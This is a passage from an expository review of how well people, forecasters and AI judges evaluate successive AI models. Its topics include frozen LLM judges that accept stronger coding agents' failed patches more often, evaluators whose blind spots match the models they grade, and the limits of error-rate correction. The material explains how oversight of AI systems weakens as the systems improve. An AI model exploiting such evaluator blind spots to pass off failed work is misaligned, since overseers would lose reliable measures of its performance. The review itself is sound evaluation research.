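Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure counts only the matches the model displayed, and the new model displayed more of them. On their benchmark, it retrieved 76% of true matches, compared with 54% for the old one. Multiplying each model's retrieval rate by the share of displayed matches that people found suggests that people and software together would find very roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old. People can evidently benefit from an upgrade they haven't noticed, even if they hardly improve at their own part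 of the job.

Participants had little chance to learn either model in eight searches with the models switching at random, so a second study used ten people who already knew the old model. All were active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photographs and kept a diary, and they could switch between the two labelled models. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and using both for 19.

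Despite their experience, the users disagreed about what had changed. One thought the new model looked first at hairstyles, and another thought it concentrated on the eyes and nose. One came to believe that it read words attached to the photographs. Some found it faster, though the old and new models took the same time to retrieve results. Evidently, telling experienced users that a model is new isn't enough for them to know how to adjust.

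### From one answer to the next

People extrapolate from the answers they have seen a model give, even without an earlier version to go by. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, and then asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

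For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change anyone's mind about the second, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to have an effect. A small language model trained on the 18,972 responses they collected could predict fairly well when people would change their minds. It predicted that they would do so more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Failing an easy question especially makes people doubt a model on harder ones, while passing it has little effect on their expectations.

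These are sensible ways to judge a person. A student who can do multivariable calculus, for example, can surely do single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues use the same subjects to show how a more capable model can serve people worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If she concludes that the second can do any mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds, it will be wrong a third of the time.

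Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly tracked the players' positions in one puzzle about a football team but failed an almost identical puzzle. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a series of simple sums wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's predicted beliefs fit eight models' actual answers. If b is the believed chance that a model answers a question correctly, the score for that question is b when the model is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. A larger α penalizes misplaced trust more heavily. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her confidence exceeds α ÷ (1 + α).

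| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the user needed only 50% confidence and worst when she needed 99%. This reversal is the paper's headline result, but the scores at 99% differ only slightly. They range from 0.379 to 0.392, and each is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also come from the trained predictor, and the formula gives partial credit for partial belief instead of counting how often anyone's confidence would reach 99%.

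At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give either Alpaca or GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails. GPT-4 fails fewer questions, but people seem no better at predicting which ones than they are with Alpaca.

The survey participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, so they were novices by design. Vafa and colleagues expect the function to change as people come to understand language models better. Their survey doesn't test whether months of working with one model would help someone guess the next model's real gaps more accurately.

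### Judging an opponent by its old games

Predicting how well a later system will do overall differs from predicting where it will fail. Lee Sedol's match against DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a famous example of the first problem. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind published the games in January 2016, and Lee, one of the best players in the world, judged from them that he would beat the program 5–0 or 4–1. On the eve of their match in March, after hearing DeepMind explain how AlphaGo worked, he was less sure that he would win every game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

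Lee may well have judged the October games correctly, but DeepMind kept improving the program in the months before he played it. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee about 600 points above the one that played Fan on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess and Go players. With a gap that large, the stronger side should win about 97% of games, though ratings based largely on games between programs are only a rough guide to play against people. Although Lee knew as much about Go as anybody alive, his information about AlphaGo was five months old, and he made too little allowance for that.

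### Forecasts made in 2022

One anecdote can't establish a general tendency, but forecasting tournaments can come closer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked 169 people about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were specialists in the subject and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers, including four about AI. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

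| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how likely the four results were. The specialists did better, giving probabilities that were on average two and a half times as high as the superforecasters'. But Brier scores calculated from these figures, where lower is better, are 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, and answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The four results are closely related, however, so they are more like one big surprise than four separate ones.

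Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon would be captured, so they did not underestimate every technology.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, 73% of whom said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Most of that group had five years or less. The starting scores below date from before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3.

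| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
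| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The median forecasts for research and mathematics were nearly exact, the one for software repairs was too high, and the other three were too low. Epoch AI thinks some people underestimated hacking scores because they didn't extend the existing trend, or because they expected companies to avoid publishing results that looked dangerous. The starting figure for revenue was also partly out of date, which would have lowered those forecasts.

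Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fair idea of how much they didn't know, but for revenue only 58% did.

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. News of a stronger model made the forecasts much more accurate, though people slightly overreacted to it.

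### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, came third in that survey. In her review of it on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too optimistic for almost every benchmark and far too low for revenue.

In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts, including one for METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best published figure was then just under 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

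In February METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now expected more than 100 hours by December, if anybody could measure it.

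In November METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This allows only a rough comparison with Cotra's forecasts, since a model would presumably have a longer horizon on the old tasks. Even so, the January forecast she later rejected looks closer than its replacement. She seems to have revised her forecast too much after one startling model, as survey respondents did after o3.

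Other forecasts for 2026 looked low almost as soon as people made them. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest time horizon by December at the stricter standard of 80% success, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left.

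### Do people who test models forecast better?

None of these studies groups forecasters by how much time they have spent testing models, so the best available evidence is about people with related expertise. Specialists were less wrong than superforecasters about AI benchmarks in 2022, but the results in biology look different.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Both groups expected language models to take until 2030 to reach certain risky capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that models reached some of these within months. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

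The institute also had people predict the result of a randomised trial of how much language models helped people with laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, which suggests that they had expected the models to help more. The same field may have underrated how soon models would pass a written test and overrated how much they would help with laboratory work. Years in a laboratory teach someone how hard the work is, but not how a model will do on an exam or how a novice will use its advice.

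Individual testers haven't predicted especially well. UK AISI's prediction about its own hacking test failed, for example. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations again. Two such surprises in a row suggest that the researcher didn't raise those expectations enough after the first. But people are more likely to write about failed forecasts than correct ones, so blog posts probably make testers look worse at forecasting than they are.

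Most of the wrong forecasts about AI capabilities were too low, but those for software repairs, Cotra's for most 2025 benchmarks, and apparently those for the laboratory trial were too high. Raising every forecast would therefore reduce some errors and increase others.

She might do better by extending the trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended past trends, although that result covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving things unrelated to AI. Extending a trend in benchmark scores requires only the older model's results, not experience with the model. It also doesn't help the doctor, who needs to know which patients the new version will get wrong and can't learn that from a rising accuracy figure.

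## Do AI judges prepared on older models work on newer ones?

With AI judges, an experimenter can fill all four cells of a crossed experiment, which is rarely possible with people. A fixed judge also doesn't get tired or gradually raise its standards, so if it does worse on a new model's work, the work is probably the reason.

The results may not carry over fully to people. The AI judges in the main training experiment learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples, while a person may adjust after a few dozen, or just from being told that the model is new, and can also look things up. But people also defer to models with a good reputation, which an AI judge can't do if the answer's source is hidden. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether experience goes out of date than about how fast a person's would.

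### Judges of mathematics

Singh and colleagues ran their crossed experiment on olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine models each attempted every problem 20 times. The four older or smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, while the five newer or larger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, got 42% to 50%. No model scored in between, so any cutoff in that gap produces the same weak and strong groups.

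Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and the judge had to pick the right one. The same model wrote both answers, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score zero.

Three language models served as judges, and none judged its own answers. Each was trained on about 70,000 pairs in one of three ways. Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) trained the judge to reproduce GPT-4o's correct explanations and verdicts. Preference training (direct preference optimisation) trained it to favour GPT-4o's correct judgements over its incorrect ones. The third method combined the two.

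The table shows percentage scores on problems that weren't in the training data. The last two columns show the drop from weak to strong output and the gain from retraining.

| Judge and training | Weak-trained, weak output | Weak-trained, strong output | Strong-trained, weak output | Strong-trained, strong output | Drop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
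| Llama 3.1 8B, preference | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B, imitation | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, preference | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 24B, imitation | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 24B, preference | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
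| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Every judge trained on weak output did worse on strong output, and retraining always helped. Each test had about 2,500 pairs, so chance alone can move a score by about two points either way, and the smallest effects mean little. According to the paper's text, Mistral 24B gained the most, and larger judges benefit more from retraining. In its table of scores, however, Ministral 8B gained the most, and the larger judge has no clear advantage.

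### Unfamiliar or just harder?

In six of the nine rows, the gain is at least as large as the drop, so by the arithmetic of the crossed experiment, missing experience explains the whole drop. Strong answers are still harder for an untrained judge, as the three models initially scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on them than on weak answers. Training on strong answers usually made up for this, but in the two smaller judges that learned by imitation, retraining recovered almost none of the drop (Llama) or half of it (Ministral).

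Judges trained on strong models' answers were on average 4.1 points better than the other judges on strong answers and 1.1 points worse on weak ones. Eight of the nine scored lower on weak answers than on strong ones, although weak answers are easier for untrained models to judge. Familiarity seems the natural explanation, because if strong models' answers were simply better training material, judges trained on them should have done better on weak answers too.

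Judges transferred better from newer, stronger models to older, weaker ones than the reverse. Judges trained on strong output scored at most 3.3 points lower on weak output than judges trained on weak output, and three scored slightly higher. A company that retrains its judge for a new model can therefore usually stop using the old judge.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields such as law and psychology. The drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the gains were 1.3 to 4.4. Judges trained on strong output also did 0.7 points better on weak output on average, so part of the gain there seems to come from better training. How quickly a judge becomes outdated seems to depend on the subject.

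All of these "strong" models are well behind those of late 2026, and the two groups were only one or two generations apart. A judge's performance might drop much more over a gap of several generations.

### Updating an old judge

Training a new judge from scratch for every release takes a lot of compute. Continual training, which trains the old judge further on the new material, takes less. Singh and colleagues tried this with preference training, adding about 1,000 training steps on strong output to the judge's original 2,800 on weak output.

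They describe the result as the most balanced of the three options, and the updated judges did perform more evenly on old and new output. Mistral 24B's gap between the two, for example, shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8, but partly because it got 1.7 points worse on old output. It improved by only 0.7 points on new output.

On strong answers to new problems, judges trained from scratch on strong output beat those updated through continual training by 3.7 to 4.3 points. On weak answers, neither kind was consistently better. The updated judges were trained much less on strong output, so more training steps might have closed the gap. As tested, continual training looks like a reasonable way to reduce the amount of training, though not as good as starting from scratch.

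### New questions cost more than new models

The table covers only problems new to the judges. Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on fresh answers to problems from their training data. Mistral 24B, trained on strong output by both methods, scored 81.3% on the familiar problems and 71.1% on the new ones. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by no more than 1.7 points, so the familiar problems weren't easier.

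The judges lost an average of 4.9 points when a problem was new to them, compared with 3.6 points when the kind of model was new. This is probably because a judge that has seen the right answer to a problem many times only needs to check whether a new attempt reaches it. The same may be true of people who grade a familiar set of questions.

Companies usually check a judge by testing it on new models' answers to a standard set of questions. If the judge was trained on that same set, its score will overstate how well it judges.

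### A fixed judge and 35 coding agents

Many software teams write instructions for a leading model to act as a judge instead of training one, and they keep using it while the agents it grades improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured how such a judge's errors change from one agent to the next.

Li collected the patches that 35 public coding agents had written for the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an agent receives a real issue from an open-source project, such as a bug report, and writes a patch. The issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the project's own tests. All 35 agents ran on the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models or settings, and they resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues.

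Three AI judges read each issue and patch, but not the tests, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before finishing, so Li reports its results separately. The false positive rate is the share of failed patches that a judge accepts.

| Judge | Median false positive rate | Range across agents | Median share of working patches rejected |
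|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges were fairly good at recognising working patches but often poor at spotting failed ones. The variation between agents matters more, because a single false positive rate can't describe a judge that accepts 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95% of another's.

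Agents of different ability fail on different issues, which could produce some of this spread, so Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which the judges accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the capable agents' working patches, but that share rose more slowly with capability, so their Youden index (the share of working patches accepted minus the share of failed patches accepted) fell.

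Li then tried eight versions of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 issues and found an even stronger correlation, averaging 0.94. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to mini-SWE-agent, though it may still be specific to these issues. In a third dataset, with expert verdicts on four web-browsing agents, all 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. Four agents are too few for a statistically significant correlation.

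None of these judges had been trained on particular agents' patches, so Li measured something like the drop in a crossed experiment but did not measure anything comparable to the gain. Training on strong agents' failed patches might help, as similar training did in mathematics, but that has not been tested here.

### Why do judges accept a strong agent's failures?

A strong agent's failures might be near misses. Li reasoned that an agent that fails a task most others solve has probably come close, so its failure may fool a judge. The web-browsing data fitted this idea. Li predicted the same for code before looking at the verdicts, but found the opposite. False acceptance fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that solved an issue went from none to all. Perhaps a bad patch is easier to recognise when the issue has an easy solution.

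Agents usually finish with a message saying what they have done, and a confident summary might also sway a judge. In an experiment with 21 agents and 100 issues, each judge saw the same patch alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. This rules out a large average effect of a short closing message, but not of a full record of the agent's work. The judges in the main experiment saw only patches, so something in the code itself must have misled them.

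Judges may also overlook mistakes that they would make themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how alike any two models were, with a measure like Cohen's kappa that bases chance agreement on the two models' accuracy. Nine models then judged the written answers without an answer key.

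Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

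Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. If that is true of code, a judge would accept more of a strong agent's failures because the judge would have made the same mistakes. This fits Li's pattern, but Li didn't measure how similar the judges' and agents' mistakes were. A cruder check is whether judges favour their own company's models, and the results for judges of web-browsing agents were mixed. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often.

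Similarity between models also makes it harder to choose a replacement for an outdated judge. One of the newest models, the obvious candidate, may have the same blind spots as the models it has to grade.

### Are the tests right?

All of Li's error rates are measured against the project's tests, which are sometimes wrong. For example, a test might fail a good patch because it requires a particular error message that the issue never mentioned. If strong agents write more of these wrongly failed patches, the judges would look too lenient with strong agents when they were right to accept the patches.

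Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' fix, without telling it the test results. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that failed but that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the patches that passed but that most judges had rejected. So the scores probably understate the judges' accuracy somewhat. But GPT-5.5 disputed strong agents' failures no more often than weak agents' (correlation −0.003), which counts against the idea that faulty tests caused the pattern.

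GPT-5.5 could share the judges' blind spots, so this check is weaker than human review. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither had returned a verdict when the paper appeared. The code and data are private for now, so others cannot rerun the analysis.

### Telling close versions apart

A team deciding whether to release an update usually needs to compare two versions of similar ability. But automatic evaluators tend to be validated on the easier task of ranking models that differ widely in ability.

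In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared eight popular evaluators with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on which of two anonymous models answered better. One evaluator, length-controlled AlpacaEval, scores a model by how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. Its ranking and the voters' had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.87, which means they put about 93% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. For models within two points of each other, a typical reported improvement, the correlation was 0.20, or about 60% of pairs. Some loss is inevitable because the voters' ranking is also less certain for close models, but 60% agreement isn't much help in comparing them.

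Using a fixed reference model also makes it hard to distinguish models whose abilities are far from the reference's. If the reference is far better than two models, it beats both every time, and both score zero. Xu and colleagues found that evaluators of this kind rank models well only within a certain band of capability, generally near the reference model's level. Human votes show the same limitation. When they took people's votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models only by their results against one reference, the correlation with the full ranking stayed below 0.6 for all ten references they tried. AlpacaEval's standard reference is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. As newer models beat it nearly every time, their scores will cluster near the maximum.

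Li's judges graded each patch on its own, without a reference model, and they also ranked the 35 agents fairly well (Kendall's tau from 0.71 to 0.79). Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, mostly model upgrades such as Claude Opus 4 to 4.5. The judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average, and half of the true differences were smaller than five points.

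In eight of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs, each with three judges), a judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. One pair combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a higher effort setting with a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. The change lowered the success rate by 0.4 points on the tests, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a rise of 9.6 points.

The judges also missed three improvements that the tests detected. A judge with constant error rates would have done worse on this count, because constant errors shrink every measured difference between agents. In Li's simulations, such a judge reached a different conclusion from the tests in about 33% of comparisons, against 18% for the real judges. The real judges' leniency towards stronger agents happened to widen the differences again, but a company can hardly rely on that, since the same leniency produced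 false upgrades.

A judge can confidently rank two models in the wrong order. On retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, as measured by the final state of the shop's database. According to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, it was 17.8 points higher. The shop's written policy told agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, but the database check did not test for it. Those rejections had some basis in the policy's wording, so a team needs to decide what counts as success before it can measure how often a judge is wrong.

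### Correcting with the old error rates

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can try to correct the judged success rate. This is error-rate correction. Suppose the true success rate is s. The judge accepts most of the real successes and some of the failures, so:

judged rate = true positive rate × s + false positive rate × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

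s = (judged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The divisor is the judge's Youden index. The formula requires the judge's two error rates, and a team may be tempted to measure them once, on the old version, and reuse them for each update.

In a hypothetical case, a judge accepts 90% of successes from both the old and new versions of a model, but the new version's failures are more convincing, so the judge's false positive rate rises from 20% to 35%.

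| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Judged success rate | 62% | 70.75% | 8.75 points |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 72.5% | 12.5 points |

For the old version, the judged rate is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 62%, and the correction recovers the true rate of 60%. For the new version, whose true rate is 65%, the judged rate is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 70.75%. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.7075 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 72.5%. The true gain is 5 points, the judged gain is 8.75, and the corrected gain is 12.5, so the correction doubles the error from 3.75 points to 7.5.

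The uncorrected figure contains two errors that partly cancel. A judge with a Youden index of 0.7 shrinks a true gain of 5 points to 3.5, and the judge's new leniency adds 0.15 × 0.35 = 5.25 points of undeserved acceptances, for a total of 8.75. Dividing by 0.7 corrects the shrinkage, which had partly offset the leniency, but also raises the undeserved 5.25 points to 7.5. With a Youden index of 0.3, they would become 17.5.

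The correction would have given exactly 65% if the false positive rate had stayed at 20%. In this example, correcting is better than doing nothing only if the rate rises by less than about 1.8 points or falls by up to 10 points. But Li's results suggest that the rate usually rises for a more capable version.

On the real coding agents, correcting with the old version's error rates made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' typical Youden indices were 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by them multiplied every error by roughly three to five. In 35% of comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to the nearer of those limits.

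Changed error rates don't explain all of this, because the division also magnifies sampling noise. In Li's simulations of a judge with constant error rates for each task, correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varied between judges. Claude Opus 5.5's error rose from 3.5 points to 5.2 on the smaller sample it finished. With the web-browsing agents, the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7.

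Re-scoring a fixed set of old outputs would not have revealed the problem, because such anchor items show whether the judge has changed, and here the patches changed. Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same patch, though. When Li gave the three judges 100 of the old patches again, they returned the same verdict on 86 to 91 of them.

### Auditing both versions

Li recommends a paired audit of current outputs instead. The team draws tasks at random, finds out whether each version really succeeded on each task, and averages the differences. The judge's errors can't bias this estimate, because it uses only the true results.

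The judge's verdicts can still be used through prediction-powered inference, which starts from its verdicts on all the tasks and uses the audited tasks to measure and remove its errors. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, this narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions by only about 5%, from 14.9 points to 14.2. Intervals based on the judge alone contained the true difference just 80% of the time.

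The saving is small because successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ can help show which version is better, and the judge's verdicts on these are unreliable. Li also cites a theorem that limits how many labels a judge can save when it is weaker than the model it grades.

Audits of close versions are therefore large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, a team needs roughly

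number of tasks = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

where g is the difference in success rates and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ. For a difference of 5 points and results that differ on a quarter of the tasks, that is about 778 tasks. A judge as informative as the typical one for web-browsing agents would cut this to 613, and one like the coding judges only to about 740. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues in all, so even a complete audit of it couldn't reliably detect a five-point improvement of this kind. A team that cares only about a fixed pool of 300 tasks, not about future work in general, would need 217 of them, or 202 with the better judge.

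Li suggests using the judge to choose which comparisons to audit, and treating 40 tasks as a rough minimum. Code is easy to audit by running tests. Where no test exists, experts have to supply the true results, so the audit depends on whether they can judge the new version's work.

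## Must an evaluator be as capable as the system being judged?

Practice with a new model can help only evaluators who can already judge its work. Someone who knows no calculus won't learn to find subtle mistakes in calculus proofs by grading a thousand of them; she needs to learn calculus first. But she may not need to be as good at it as the model, and in some fields evaluators can judge work far beyond what they could produce.

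### Checking can be much easier than producing

A person looking for the prime factors of 8,051 could try each prime number in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the work of searching. Anyone with a reliable check could also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, but this might take too long to be practical.

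Games can be even easier to evaluate. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, so she can tell which of two engines won a game even if both would easily beat any grandmaster, although she couldn't say which move decided it.

A program with tests is similar, since running the tests takes seconds and writing the program may take days. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a proper checker accepts only what is true, takes far less effort than producing the work, and remains reliable against a system trained to fool it. The paper finds such checkers only where proof software, the execution of a program or the rules of a game can determine whether the work is correct. Even execution shows only what a program does on the inputs somebody tries, as Wen's student evaluators found.

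Writing good tests is a kind of production. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes deciding whether an answer meets a standard from writing out the full standard, which requires generating it from scratch. A grader may therefore apply a specialist's rubric well but be unable to write one for a model whose knowledge exceeds hers.

Even without an exact check, an evaluator can often recognise work somewhat better than her own. People recognise names on a list that they couldn't recall unprompted. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes the same gap between recognition and recall in language models, and notes that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Such judgements are approximate but useful. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose the candidate it scored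 highest from a large set, and achieved half the improvement that a perfect judge would have.

### When checking means redoing the work

A long argument is harder to check than it looks. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), AI judges read worked solutions, some intact, some missing a necessary step, and some containing an invented fact. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step, and 2.0% of the intact ones. Subtracting the rate for intact solutions gives a Youden index of about 0.27 for invented facts and 0.03 for missing steps. No judge flagged more than 22.0% of the solutions with a missing step. An invented fact appears on the page, but to notice a missing step a judge has to work out how the argument should have gone, which is much of the work of writing it.

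Research plans and forecasts are harder to judge. Whether a plan will succeed depends on experiments nobody has run, and the safety researchers who labelled proposals for the TASTE benchmark agreed barely more often than they would have by chance before they discussed them. An evaluator can check a forecast for arithmetic errors and overlooked precedents before the event, but to judge it any further she has to do the forecaster's job and make her own forecast.

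Some models judge answers much less reliably when they can't answer the question themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts marked each answer, and then five of the models marked them too. Llama 3.3 70B agreed fairly well with the analysts on questions it could answer itself (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly on the others (0.21). For Phi-4 the figures were 0.48 and 0.07. Yi 1.5 34B, however, was about equally poor on both.

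Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person closed most of the gap. Llama's agreement rose to 0.74 on the questions it could answer and 0.72 on those it couldn't, because it only had to compare two answers. But someone has to write the correct answers, and each of the new finance questions took about an hour to create. Using a model to write them is risky. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark, 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

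### How much a weaker judge's verdicts are worth

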